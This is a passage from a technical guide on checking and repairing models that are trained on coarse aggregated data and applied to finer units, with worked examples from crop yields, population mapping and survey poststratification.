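The analyst also averages this over the uncertainty in the fitted patterns and variances. Because the weights are uncorrelated, the sum equals the expected squared difference between the variable at a point and its average over the unit. CAGE is therefore a modelled version of within-unit variance. CAGE for fertiliser use in the earlier country, with farms as the smallest units, would be 8.91 in every district, out of a total variance of 10.

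To calculate CAGE, an analyst needs data on the variable and a fitted spatial model. CAGE gives one number per coarse unit, and zero means that averaging loses nothing. A map of these numbers shows where an average represents its members poorly, which a single ratio of standard deviations can't show. Bradley and colleagues also use CAGE to draw regions, by generating many candidate groupings and keeping the one with the lowest value. If the only data are coarse averages, however, the estimated fine variation and the resulting CAGE both come mostly from the spatial model's assumptions.

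Daw and colleagues extended the criterion to several variables at once. Their version accounts for the correlations among the variables and gives one number per unit for the whole set. They prove that using these correlations makes the estimate more precise. Their version also avoids a matrix calculation in the original that is unstable and sometimes impossible. It suits a model with many related inputs, but it is still descriptive. A transfer would be safe if the value were zero for the inputs and the outcome together, but a high value can't be used to predict how large the error will be.

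Duque and colleagues' S-maup test needs only the number of small areas, the number of regions they will form, and a measure of how strongly neighbouring areas resemble each other in the variable. It returns a score between 0 (insensitive to aggregation) and 1 (very sensitive), which the analyst compares with a critical value from a published table. A score above the critical value means that merging the areas will probably change the variable's variance.

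In the South African data, the test indicated that an analyst could merge the 206 municipalities into as few as 136 regions without significantly changing the variance of any variable in a wage equation. Duque and colleagues then refitted the equation on 1,000 random groupings into 136 regions. For each coefficient, at least 98.7% of the estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval. With 52 regions, the coefficients varied much more. This suggests that when the variances of the variables are stable, the relation between them can be stable too, although this is only one example and the test itself does not examine relations.

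S-maup is less reliable for variables whose values cluster strongly. With 900 areas and the strongest clustering in the simulations, it detected only 49% of real changes in variance. The published formula also doesn't reproduce the paper's examples. For 1,000 areas merged into 400 with almost no clustering, it gives about 0.30, but the paper lists 0.24. The test is mainly useful for planning an aggregation before anyone has drawn the regions, because an analyst who already has the inputs at both levels can calculate the two variances directly.

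### Energy spectra for gridded data

For gridded data, an energy spectrum shows how much of a variable's variance comes from waves of each frequency. To compute it, the analyst applies a Fourier transform to the input on each grid and sums the squared wave amplitudes at each frequency.

The comparison can reveal a shift that the spread check misses. Suppose a field consists of two waves, one with two cycles and a variance of 8, and the other with seven cycles and a variance of 2. The table shows what an eight-point training grid would contain if its values were samples, and what it would contain if they were averages.

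| Data | Variance at 1 cycle | At 2 cycles | At 7 cycles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine grid | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Eight samples | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Eight averages | 0.04 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |

The samples have the same total variance as the fine grid, so the ratio of standard deviations is 1 and doesn't reveal that the seven-cycle wave appears as a false one-cycle wave. Averaging nearly eliminates the false wave but also weakens the genuine two-cycle wave.

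Two features of the spectra are warning signs. Variance above the training grid's limit, here 20% of the total, is detail that was absent from the model's training data. A mismatch below the limit means that sampling or averaging has distorted the waves that both grids can represent.

An analyst can also compare the spectrum of the model's predictions with that of the data. This comparison exposed the fault when Sakarvadia and colleagues' networks produced fine waves from data that had none. But a spectrum doesn't show how the waves line up, so a sharp weather front and random noise can have the same spectrum even though a model may handle one far better than the other. If a field's opposite edges don't match, its spectrum will also contain spurious high frequencies unless the analyst first tapers the values towards the edges.

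### False alarms and missed failures

The two invented countries from earlier differ only in their soils, so every check on the fertiliser data gives the same warning for both. Yet a linear model transfers perfectly in the country where soil is equally good everywhere.

An alarm is therefore a reason to check how the model extrapolates. A random forest would predict poorly on the farms beyond its training range even if their soil were equally good, so the alarm would be justified in that case.

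The opposite mistake is harder to notice. In a country with the same slopes as the one with poor soils, 0.5 between districts and 2 within them, fertiliser use might vary mostly between districts, with B = 9 and W = 1. The standard deviation would then be 3.00 among averages of 100 farms and 3.16 among farms, a ratio of 1.05. Only 6% of farms would lie beyond two training standard deviations, and the best possible classifier would be right 51% of the time. Nearly every farm would be inside the area of applicability.

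The line fitted to the districts has a slope of 0.50. If one farm uses two more bags of fertiliser than its neighbour, the model predicts one more sack of grain, but the true difference is four. The predictions would still separate high-yielding districts from low-yielding ones, but they would badly mislead a farmer deciding how much fertiliser to buy.

Linnenbrink and colleagues warn of the same danger on real maps. If the inputs omit an important factor, such as soil quality in this example, a place can resemble the training data on every available input and still have a different relation between those inputs and the outcome. Only harvest data from individual farms would reveal the error.

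## Testing the model at the target level

Most modellers already have published totals of the measured outcomes for their coarse units, and can use them for two cheap tests before paying to measure target units.

### Adding up the predictions

In the sum check, the modeller adds up the predictions for the target units inside each coarse unit and compares the result with the known total. Researchers who sharpen satellite images have a similar rule that blurring the sharpened image should give back the original (*Hyperspectral pansharpening*, 2015). *Multi-spectral Image Panchromatic Sharpening, Outcome and Process Quality Assessment Protocol* (2017) calls this property necessary but not sufficient.

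In the earlier census unit of 600 people, for example, a map that puts 200 people in each of the three cells passes the check perfectly. So does a map that swaps the 480 people in the tower blocks with the 30 at the edge of town. For maps already rescaled to the official totals, the check catches only bookkeeping errors, such as a cell assigned to two units.

The check is more useful before rescaling, at least for nonlinear models. In the earlier example of the ideal fertiliser dose, farms lose 10 sacks on average but the transferred model predicts 18.9, and comparing the sums would reveal the error. For a straight line, the check only repeats the training-level test, because the average of the line's predictions for a district's farms always equals its prediction for the district's average inputs. The misleading line from the country with poor soils would therefore do as well on this check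 as it did when fitted to the districts.

A stricter version uses totals withheld from training. Arambepola, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *A simulation study of disaggregation regression for spatial disease mapping*, tried this on simulated malaria cases in India and Madagascar, so they knew the true rate in every map cell. Their model made a prediction for each cell but learned only from area totals. They withheld a fifth of the areas at a time, added up the predicted cases in those areas, and correlated the resulting rates with the true ones.

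In the most realistic setting, where the model lacked several of the inputs that drove the disease, the score on withheld totals had a correlation of 0.52 with the accuracy of the cell map. Roughly a tenth of the cell maps were poor, with a correlation below 0.6 between predicted and true rates, yet more than half of those scored above 0.75 on the withheld totals. A high score on withheld totals is therefore only weak evidence that the cell map is accurate, though a low score is still a reason to worry.

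The same simulations show why every test needs a simple baseline. When the areas were large and the model lacked important inputs, giving each cell its area's average rate worked better than the model in 18% to 45% of runs, depending on the country and the number of missing inputs.

### Rehearsing the move one level up

A modeller with district data can't test a move from districts to farms, but can test a move from provinces to districts. This rehearsal has seven steps:

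1. Merge the training units into larger ones, and recalculate their inputs and outcomes in the same way that the original coarse values arose.
2. Set aside some of the merged units for testing, together with all the original units inside them.
3. Train the model on the remaining merged units.
4. Predict the outcomes of the original units in the test areas, with the same rescaling that the real predictions will get.
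5. Train a second model on the original units outside the test areas, and score it on the same test units. As with the county crop models, the comparison is fair only if both models had access to the same years and places.
6. Score a simple baseline, such as spreading each total evenly.
7. Compare the errors of the two models. The difference is the loss from the rehearsed move.

Metzger, Vargas-Muñoz and colleagues (2022) carried out nearly this procedure in *Fine-grained Population Mapping from Coarse Census Counts and Open Geodata*. They merged Tanzania's 3,654 wards into 170 districts and Zambia's 1,421 wards into 150 constituencies. They tested the kind of random forest that Stevens and colleagues introduced and their own neural network, POMELO. POMELO predicts the number of people per building in each 100-metre cell and learns by comparing the predicted population, summed over a region's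 cells, with the region's census count. Their baseline divided each region's total in proportion to the number of buildings. The table gives R² for ward populations.

| Method | Tanzania, trained on districts | Tanzania, trained on wards | Zambia, trained on constituencies | Zambia, trained on wards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| POMELO | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
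| Number of buildings (no training) | 0.65 | | 0.82 | |

In Tanzania, training the random forest on districts instead of wards multiplied its squared error by 2.4 and made it less accurate than the building count. The forest trained on wards did much better than the building count, so the inputs were good enough. POMELO lost very little accuracy in either country when it was trained on the coarser units.

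The forest's loss may exaggerate the effect of the change of level, because the district-trained forest also had far fewer training examples. Metzger and colleagues trained on three-fifths of the regions at a time, which in Tanzania means about 100 districts or 2,200 wards. In the real move from wards to cells, the forest would be trained on all the wards. Training a third model on 100 randomly chosen wards would help separate the effect of the change of level from that of having fewer examples. If this model did as badly as the district-trained forest, a shortage of examples would explain the loss.

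In another respect, the rehearsal was too easy, because it tested a much smaller change of scale than the real task involves. A Tanzanian district contains about 21 wards, but a ward contains about 30,000 cells, of which some 2,300 are built up. A small change of scale can hide the differences between methods. Mozambique's data allowed a merger of only 2.6 regions at a time on average, and every method then had an R² of about 0.83, so Metzger and colleagues left the country out of this test. *Magnify Your Population* (2020), a study of socioeconomic census data, found that models that predicted census block groups well did not necessarily generalise to finer scales.

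Testing at several levels of aggregation shows whether the loss of accuracy is growing. *High-resolution Population Maps Derived from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2* (2023) describes merging Puerto Rico's 945 census regions in stages, down to 16, and retraining a population model each time. The model still did well with 128 regions, but its R² fell to 0.45 with 16. The paper suggests that the model was so robust because it used a building detector trained beforehand. Accuracy that holds steady over several mergers is better evidence than one good result, although each merger also leaves fewer training examples.

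A rehearsal can also miss the problem completely. Suppose a modeller in the country with poor soils merges the districts at random into provinces of ten. Merging reduces both parts of the variance of fertiliser use tenfold, so the slope among provinces is 0.62, the same as among districts. With enough provinces, the rehearsal shows no loss. But applying the model to farms adds 15 to the squared error, because the slope changes only within districts. A rehearsal is reliable only if the relation changes in much the same way at both steps, and the modeller needs a reason from outside the rehearsal to believe that it does.

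Image sharpening shows how a test on reduced data can mislead. Many satellites take a sharp black-and-white picture and a blurrier colour one, and software combines them into a sharp colour picture. No true sharp colour picture exists, so researchers usually blur and shrink both images, then train a network to reproduce the original colour image from them. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Alignment Degradation Learning for Pansharpening*, found that as training went on, one network's score rose on the reduced images and fell on the full-size ones. They attribute this to the artificial blur, which differs from what real sensors produce. The full-size score is only a proxy, because it is calculated without a true image.

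*On the validation of pansharpening methods* (2021) reports that images at half the original resolution still resemble the originals, while those at a quarter differ a lot, which casts doubt on whether conclusions from the quarter-size images carry over. This favours small steps, but Mozambique's data show that a step can be too small to reveal anything, so the practical compromise is to try several sizes. If a model fails a rehearsal with enough training examples, that is a strong warning, but a model that passes still needs to be checked against outcomes at the target level.

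### How many target units to measure

Suppose a modeller wants to know a model's bias, the average of prediction minus outcome, to within 3 units with 95% confidence. If the errors have a standard deviation of 15, the average of n independent errors has a standard error of 15/√n, so

n = (1.96 × 15/3)² ≈ 96

The standard deviation should come from a small pilot sample at the target level. Training-level errors are usually too small to use here.

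Visiting 96 scattered farms is expensive, so surveyors often measure several in each place. If neighbours have similar errors, the standard correction in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* is to multiply the sample size by the factor that applied earlier to averages of similar farms,

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of units per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters, in this case of the errors. With clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the sample grows to about 183. The table shows the trade-off for the same correlation.

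| Units per cluster | Units needed | Clusters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 5 | 135 | 27 |
| 10 | 183 | 19 |
| 50 | 567 | 12 |

At least ten clusters are needed, however many farms each one contains. According to the educational guide, most such correlations are between 0 and 0.20. At a correlation of 0.20, clusters of 10 would require 269 units.

Other measures can need larger samples than bias does. *Prediction of adherence to treatment with statins and anti-platelet drugs*, a study of stroke patients, works through the usual formulas. If R² is about 0.5, estimating it to within 0.05 takes 769 independent patients. For the slope of observed on predicted values, explained below, the formula is

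n = slope² × (1 − R²)/(standard error² × R²) + 1

If the true slope is 1 and the R² is 0.5, it takes about 97 units to estimate the slope to within 0.2, and about 385 to estimate it to within 0.1.

### Which units to measure

A simple random sample can miss the units that matter most. If 2% of a map's cells are very dense, 96 random cells will include about two of them on average, and none 14% of the time. It is safer to divide the cells into groups, sample each group at random, and weight the results by each group's true share of the map's cells.

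Suppose 2% of cells are dense, 48% are ordinary and 50% are nearly empty, and the modeller measures 32 cells of each type. On average, the model predicts 40 people too few in dense cells, 1 too many in ordinary cells and the right number in nearly empty ones. Weighting these errors by each type's share of cells gives an overall bias of 0.02 × (−40) + 0.48 × 1 = −0.3 people per cell, whereas an unweighted average of the sample would give −13. The weighted figure is correct for the whole map, but a vaccination team working in tower blocks needs the dense-cell figure of −40.

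The sampling groups must be based on information available for every cell. Predicted density alone is a poor choice, because a model that flattens the extremes will not identify the densest places. Building counts are better, and a high dissimilarity index can flag cells with unusual combinations of inputs. The sample should also include some cells that the map shows as unpopulated, because only those can reveal a hamlet the map has missed.

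The test sample should include several target units from at least some of the coarse units, because a sample with one farm per district can't directly show whether the model distinguishes farms within a district. Sampling this way makes the estimate of bias less precise for the same total number of farms, as the cluster formula shows.

### What to calculate

For a numerical outcome, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* recommends checking at least R², the average bias, the slope of observed on predicted values, and the variance of the errors. The slope comes from a regression with the predictions as the input and the observed outcomes as the output. A slope of 1 means that when two predictions differ by one sack, the outcomes differ by one sack on average. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together.

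After a change of level, the modeller should also calculate this slope within coarse units, by subtracting the district averages from each farm's prediction and outcome before running the regression.

The table applies these measures to two countries. One is the country with poor soils, where fertiliser use varies mostly within districts. The other is the country where it varies mostly between districts and every check on the inputs missed the problem. Both columns use the line fitted to averages of 100 farms, and each farm's harvest includes noise with a variance of 40.

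| Measure on farms | Good value | Varies mostly within districts | Varies mostly between districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of observed on predicted | 1 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| The same slope within districts | 1 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Spread of predictions divided by spread of outcomes | Equal to the correlation | 0.23 (correlation 0.67) | 0.23 (correlation 0.30) |
| Farms inside the "95%" interval | 95% | 16% | 16% |

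Bias is the easiest of these to estimate, but it doesn't show the model's failure in either country. The ordinary slope shows that the first model fails, but could easily miss the second model's failure. With 183 farms in 19 districts, its standard error in the second country would be at least 0.3, so a slope of 1.3 would be hard to distinguish from 1. The slope within districts would have a standard error of about 1, which is large but small enough to distinguish a slope of 4 from 1.

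Predictions should vary less than outcomes, because they leave out the noise. If predictions are well calibrated, their standard deviation divided by that of the outcomes equals the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Stretching the predictions until they vary as much as the outcomes makes them worse.

A small sample is enough to check interval coverage when the failure is this large. If the true coverage is 95%, the coverage measured on 96 independent farms has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect coverage of 16%, but not to reliably distinguish 95% from 92%.

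### Good on average, bad for a subgroup

A model can pass all these checks overall and still fail for some kinds of unit. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of classifiers in one setting and tested them in another. For chest X-rays, models that were more accurate at the training hospitals were usually more accurate at a new hospital too (correlation 0.86). But the researchers found a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new X-rays on which the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

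On subsets making up 6% to 75% of the new data, models that were better on average tended to do worse. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, goes somewhat beyond this evidence in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* by saying that the best model on average could be the worst for that share of the data. The tendency does not mean that the very best model came last. The researchers searched for subsets with this pattern, but it is unlikely to be an accident of the search, because it also held for models they had kept out of the search and did not appear in random subsets.

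These models were moved between hospitals or image styles, not between levels of aggregation. The warning still applies to a change of level, where averaging affects dense and varied places more than uniform ones. A modeller should list the important subgroups before seeing the results and measure enough units in each. Estimating the bias in each of four subgroups to within 3 points on the outcome's scale takes about 96 independent units per subgroup, or 384 in total.

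If nobody knows which subgroups matter, the modeller can look for the group on which the model performs worst, among all groups above a certain size, such as a tenth of the units. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) explains that this is harder than sorting units by their errors, because some of the largest errors are due to chance. The modeller has to estimate the expected error for units with given characteristics, which the data do not show directly.

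### When the target level is the coarser one

Pollsters often fit a model to individual answers to estimate a population's opinion. In multilevel regression and poststratification, they predict the answer for each type of person, such as women aged 18 to 25 with a degree, and then average the predictions, weighted by census counts. The inputs stay at the individual level, so this method avoids the problem of feeding averages into a curved model. But it is risky to choose the model by its errors on individuals.

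Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2023), in *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction*, give an example with two people whose true values are both 0. The first model predicts 0 and 1, and the second predicts −2 and 2. The mean squared error on individuals is 0.5 for the first model and 4 for the second. But the second model's errors cancel, so it gets the average right, while the first model's average is off by 0.5.

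Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) showed in *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow* that a model's score on individual respondents can mislead pollsters about the quality of its population estimates. They simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people, drew an unrepresentative sample of 1,000 from each, and fitted 15 models to every sample. They scored each model by how well it predicted respondents left out of the fit. A correlation of −1 would mean that this score agreed perfectly with the true quality of the estimates. The correlation was −0.98 for individual predictions in the sample, but only −0.53 for population estimates.

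The individual score identified the best and worst kinds of model but misranked those in between. One variable affected people's answers but hardly affected who took part in the survey, while another affected both. Models with only the second variable were almost as good as the full model at the population level, because they corrected for the unrepresentative sample. Yet the individual score rated models with only the first variable slightly higher.

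An obvious remedy is to weight each respondent's score so that the sample matches the population. In the simulation, this moved the correlation only to −0.69. Weighting cannot cure the problem because it changes how much each person's error counts, while the score still penalises each error separately. For any set of weights,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

A population estimate depends only on the average error, but the individual score usually depends mostly on the variance of the errors. In the two-person example, the second model's squared errors are both 4, so its score is 4 with any weights, while the first model's score is never above 1.

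Noise makes the ranking even harder. *Survey Statistics* (2026) discusses an example from Wang and Gelman in which 40% of a group are Democrats and three models predict 41%, 38% and 44%. Their expected log losses, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, are 0.6732, 0.6739 and 0.6763. (The post swaps the last two losses.) The post calculates that pollsters would need about 13,000 people in this one group to tell the best model from the worst. That calculation treats the two losses as coming from separate samples. Comparing the models person by person on the same sample would take about 1,500 people, still more than most polls have in one group.

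Kennedy and colleagues propose averaging the errors before squaring them. For each type of person, they subtract the observed share from the prediction of a model fitted without that type. They average these differences, weighting them by census counts, and square the result. In simulations, this score ranked the models correctly but considerably underestimated the size of the error, so it is suitable for choosing a model but not for stating its accuracy.

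The method also needs at least one respondent of every type. When Kennedy and colleagues dropped that requirement in a simulation, the samples covered only 29% of types. A trusted reference model can fill the gaps, but a poor one changed the ranking. Kuh and colleagues add that the best model for the population may not be best for a single age group or region, so pollsters need to score each estimate they plan to publish.

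### From results to a decision

The table assumes a sample large enough to estimate each measure usefully. "Refuse" means not using the model for the purpose in question.

| Pattern of results | Decision |
|---|---|
| Small bias, both slopes near 1, correct coverage, and better than the baseline in every important subgroup | Use |
| Clear bias, but both slopes near 1 | Repair the constant error |
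| Both slopes well above 1 by a similar factor, with a useful correlation | Repair the scale of the predictions |
| Slope near 1 overall but far from 1 within coarse units | Use for comparing coarse units; repair or refuse for comparisons inside them |
| Accurate predictions, but intervals that cover too few outcomes | Use the predictions; repair the intervals before publishing them |
| Good overall, but poor in one subgroup | Use elsewhere; repair or refuse for that subgroup |
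| Much worse than a target-trained model that predicts well | Repair, or use the target-trained model |
| As good as a target-trained model, but both predict poorly | Refuse until better inputs are available |
| No better than spreading each total evenly | Refuse, and use the even spread or the coarse totals |
| Accurate population estimates, but poor individual predictions | Use for the population; refuse for individuals |
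| Passes the sum check and the rehearsal, but nobody has measured target units | Refuse for decisions about single units; use only to plan where to measure |

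## Repairing the model, or declining to use it

The possible repairs depend mostly on the data. Most modellers have detailed inputs at the target level, such as satellite images, but outcomes only for coarse units.

| Data available | Remedy | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse outcomes, and fine inputs for the members of each coarse unit | Fit the averages of fine predictions to the coarse outcomes | Curved relations and unfamiliar inputs |
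| The same, plus detailed outcomes from another place | Train on both | Too little information in the coarse outcomes |
| Outcomes for some fine units | Correct or partly retrain the model | Constant errors, wrong slopes, narrow intervals |
| Coarse inputs and outcomes, plus fine inputs from any units | Make the inputs look alike at both levels | Unfamiliar inputs only |

### Fitting fine predictions to coarse outcomes

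A model can learn from coarse outcomes without receiving averaged inputs. The modeller runs it on every fine unit, averages the predictions within each group, and adjusts the model until those averages match the groups' known values:

loss = average over groups of (group's known value − average prediction for its members)²

Suppose two districts have four equal-sized fields each. Three fields in the first district are irrigated, and its average yield is 7 tonnes per hectare. One field in the second is irrigated, and its average is 5. If the model predicts a for irrigated fields and b for dry ones, then

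loss = ½ × [(7 − (3a + b)/4)² + (5 − (a + 3b)/4)²]

This is zero only when a is 8 and b is 4. The model therefore predicts yields outside the range of the district averages, which a random forest trained on those averages could not do.

A common shortcut is to copy the group's value to every member, as if someone had measured it there. The irrigated fields then have the labels 7, 7, 7 and 5, so the best prediction for them is 6.5. The best prediction for dry fields is 5.5. The difference between the two kinds of field shrinks from 4 tonnes to 1, and the predictions no longer reproduce the district averages.

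For a straight line, copying multiplies the slope by the share of the input's variance that averaging kept, which is a quarter in this example. In the earlier country with equally good soil, where averaging kept 11%, copying would reduce the slope from 2 sacks per bag to 0.22.

*AgroBench* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut. Its dataset covers 788,654 crop pixels in the United States from 2017 to 2024 and assigns each pixel its county's yield for training. It also includes each pixel's latitude and longitude, which a flexible model could use to identify the county and predict the same yield for every pixel in it.

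The benchmark averages the predictions back to counties before scoring them, so its best R² of 0.58 on unseen years does not measure how well the model predicts differences between pixels. The score also seems to pool five crops in their original units, such as pounds for cotton and bushels for corn, so part of it probably comes from telling crops apart. The paper acknowledges that county labels do not capture variation within counties. The same data could also be used to train a model with the averaged loss, because up to 300 randomly chosen pixels per county are enough to estimate the county's average prediction.

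The averaged loss corrects the error from curved relations. In the earlier example of the ideal fertiliser dose, a model trained on district averages learned y = x² + 8.91. If the modeller runs that formula on individual farms, its predictions average 8.91 too high in every district, so minimising the averaged loss gives y = x² instead. POMELO, the population network described earlier, learns in a similar way, which may be why it lost so little accuracy in Tanzania when trained on districts instead of wards.

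Like the sum check, the averaged loss does not help when the model is a straight line. In the country with poor soils, the slope would still be 0.62.

It also cannot separate the effect of an input from other differences between groups. Suppose irrigation adds 2 tonnes and the first district has better soil. Irrigated and dry fields yield 7.5 and 5.5 tonnes in the first district, and 6.5 and 4.5 in the second. The district averages are still 7 and 5, so the model still predicts 8 and 4, with a loss of zero.

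### Adding detailed outcomes from elsewhere

Machine-learning researchers call this task learning from label proportions, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome is the proportion of members with a "yes". Interest in it has grown because privacy systems from Apple and Google give advertisers results for groups of users instead of individuals.

Singh and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers behind the error bound for random groups described earlier, also studied what happens when a modeller has individual outcomes from a different population. Their training loss has three parts:

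1. the squared error on individuals in the other population, called the source
2. the averaged loss on groups in the target population
3. a penalty that is small when the model's internal features go with high and low outcomes in the same way in both populations

For the third part, they multiply each individual's features by the outcome and average the results over the source population. They do the same with group averages in the target population, then penalise the squared difference between the two averages. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in both populations.

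One test predicted wine prices outside France, with French wines as the source. The table gives the mean squared error for individual wines.

| Training data | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 | Groups of 128 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages only | 173.5 | 177.7 | 191.0 | 206.9 |
| Group averages and individual French prices | 180.9 | 184.6 | 186.0 | 186.4 |

Training on French prices alone gave an error of 195.5, and training on individual prices from the target countries gave 170.5. The French data increased the error when the groups were small and reduced it when they were large. With groups of 256, the averages alone were less useful than the French prices alone.

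In a second test, the source was American wages in 1970 and the target was wages in 2022. The older data made no difference with groups of up to 128 people and reduced the error from 1.31 to 1.25 with groups of 256. How wages depend on a person's characteristics has presumably changed since 1970, which would violate the method's assumption.

These groups were random, but real districts contain similar neighbours, which can make their averages more informative. With online sales data in groups of 512, the method's error was about 254 for random groups and 197 for groups of similar records. Averages of similar records keep more of the variation in the inputs, as in the earlier algebra. This advantage depends on the relation between inputs and outcome being the same in every group.

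In the Brazilian soybean study mentioned earlier, *Transfer learning for improved crop yield predictions in a cross-scale pathway*, Jiaying Zhang and colleagues also combined coarse local outcomes with knowledge from elsewhere. They used state average yields to adapt their US model to Brazilian municipalities.

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reports an R² of 0.57 when the training data included municipal yields. If that is the "upper limit" in its figures, the improvement from 50% to 78% of that limit means that R² rose from about 0.29 to 0.44, a large gain for a model trained without municipal yields. Predicting each state's average yield for all its municipalities would be a useful baseline, because part of the 0.44 may come from differences between states.

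### Coarse-to-fine downscaling

Murakami, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable coarse-to-fine spatial downscaling*, also fit fine predictions to coarse totals, but they add a smooth map pattern for whatever the inputs do not explain. Their model is

fine value = size weight × (regression on inputs + smooth pattern + noise)

The size weight is a quantity that the outcome should be roughly proportional to, such as office floor area for commercial electricity use. The method works as follows:

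1. Add up the equation over the fine units in each coarse unit, and fit the regression to the known totals.
2. Fit a very broad map pattern to the remaining errors.
3. Add narrower patterns one at a time, reducing the width by 10% at each step.
4. Stop when the sums nearly match the totals and narrower patterns no longer improve predictions for a held-out quarter of the coarse units.
5. Refit the model on all the coarse units, then rescale to the totals. This step is optional, because an exact match to noisy totals would pass their noise on to the fine units.

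The method assumes that the size weight is appropriate and that the same regression coefficients apply within and between coarse units. It also assumes that the remaining variation is smooth, so it would miss an abrupt change inside a coarse unit. The smooth pattern could account for a difference in soil between districts, but one total per district gives little basis for separating the effect of soil from that of fertiliser.

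Murakami and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps with 16 fine cells per coarse unit. With 100 or 225 coarse units, it was more accurate than dividing each total in proportion to the size weight, but with 25 units there was no clear gain. It was about as accurate as area-to-point kriging, an established statistical method, and on the largest of these maps it took one second, compared with 217 for kriging. The simulated data came from an equation much like the model's own, so the tests show how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

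They then divided the commercial electricity use of 308 municipalities around Tokyo among 31,172 one-kilometre cells. The map shows more use along railway lines than a division by floor area alone would. This is plausible, but they had no cell-level measurements to check it against.

The fitted coefficients are also a reason for caution. Floor area has a coefficient of −263 on its own and +267 in combination with closeness to a major road, so the regression predicts negative electricity use for most office space far from a major road. This is probably because offices are nearly always close to such roads, so the regression cannot separate the two effects using municipal totals.

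### Using some fine outcomes

With a small sample of outcomes measured at the finer level, the modeller can correct errors that don't show up in the coarse data. The simplest repair is to subtract the average error from every prediction. If the predictions are also too close together, the modeller can spread them out using the slope from a regression of observed on predicted values.

In the country with poor soils, that slope was 3.2 within districts. The modeller takes the difference between a farm's prediction and the average prediction for its district, multiplies it by 3.2, and adds the district's published average harvest. This reduces the mean squared error from 57 to about 40, which is the variance of the noise in a single farm's harvest. A sample of 183 farms in 19 districts would be enough to estimate the slope, because its standard error would be about 0.3. The errors on the same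 farms also give a realistic 95% interval of about 12 sacks either way, instead of 1.24.

If one slope is not enough, the modeller can retrain part of the model. Where fine data are easy to produce, as in simulations, mixed-resolution training includes them from the start. Bueechi and colleagues tried partial retraining on the 914 Czech fields described earlier. They fine-tuned the regional model on some fields and tested it on others. They also tested the unadjusted regional model, the field-trained model, and the regional model on regions.

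For fine-tuning, they retrained only the regional network's last layer, which combines 50 intermediate values into one yield. This left few parameters to estimate from the field data. They used 30 random splits of the field observations, each with 80% for fine-tuning and 20% for testing.

One month before harvest, the fine-tuned model had a median R² of 0.52 to 0.69, depending on the crop. This was 0.05 to 0.12 higher than for the same kind of network trained only on field data and, for maize and wheat, far higher than for the unadjusted regional model. Boosted trees trained only on field data did slightly better than the fine-tuned network for maize.

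| Crop | Regional observations | R² after fine-tuning | Share of field data needed to match the field-trained network | Field observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter wheat | 1,097 | 0.69 | A quarter | 67 for an R² above 0.6 |
| Spring barley | 747 | 0.52 | A third to a half | 112 for an R² above 0.5 |
| Maize | 282 | 0.55 | Half | 203 for an R² above 0.5 |

The paper gives both figures for barley. With only 22 wheat observations, the fine-tuned model had an R² above 0.4. The saving was greatest for the crop with the most regional data. Bueechi and colleagues think the amount of regional data explains this, though three crops are too few to be sure.

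The results were much weaker for years that the models had not seen. For maize, R² was below 0.55 in every year for every network tested on fields, and was sometimes close to zero. In 2018 maize yields were below 10 tonnes per hectare, but the fine-tuned model predicted 10 to 14. It also predicted nearly the same yield for some neighbouring fields whose harvests clearly differed. When tested on regions, the regional model had an R² above 0.5 in almost every unseen year.

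Yields on this farm changed sharply between years, and the random splits put fields from the same year in both the training and test data. A model could therefore score well by inferring the year from the satellite images and predicting that year's typical yield. Comparing the model with each year's average yield would show how well it predicts differences between fields within a year. Until someone makes that comparison, the results support fine-tuning for estimating yields on unmeasured fields in a season when some fields have been measured, but not for forecasting the next season. Bueechi and colleagues suggest asking farmers for yield estimates during the season and fine-tuning on those.

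### Making the two levels look alike

Domain-adversarial training requires no fine outcomes. It trains a network with three parts:

1. A feature extractor converts each unit's inputs into a list of numbers called features.
2. A predictor estimates the outcome from the features. It learns only from coarse units, because only they have known outcomes.
3. A discriminator tries to tell from the features whether a unit is coarse or fine.

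The training adjusts the extractor to make the predictor accurate and the discriminator inaccurate:

extractor's loss = prediction error − s × discriminator's error

The number s sets how strong the alignment is. An adaptive version, described in *An adaptive adversarial domain adaptation approach for corn yield prediction*, balances the two aims during training. In yield prediction, researchers first used these networks to move county models between regions. Bueechi and colleagues cite a study in which alignment raised R² by about 0.08, to 0.76, when a model was moved to a different ecological zone.

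A 2024 Stanford study by Ma and others, *Subfield-level Crop Yield Mapping Without Ground Truth Data*, applied the approach to a change in the level of aggregation. According to *Precrop Payoffs* (2025), the study's network estimates yields for 30-metre squares from satellite data, weather data and county yields. It uses a quantile loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally so that a network can learn a chosen percentile instead of the average.

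Bueechi and colleagues report that the aligned network had an R² of 0.48 for maize, 0.32 for soybean and 0.39 for winter wheat, only slightly worse than a model trained on field data. In the later experiment with 180,000 field records, boosted trees trained on county data and applied to fields without alignment had R² values of 0.38, 0.24 and 0.22 for the same crops, using satellite and weather inputs. Alignment may account for some of the difference, but the models and the tests also differed, so the fair comparison is between the aligned network and the same network trained without a discriminator.

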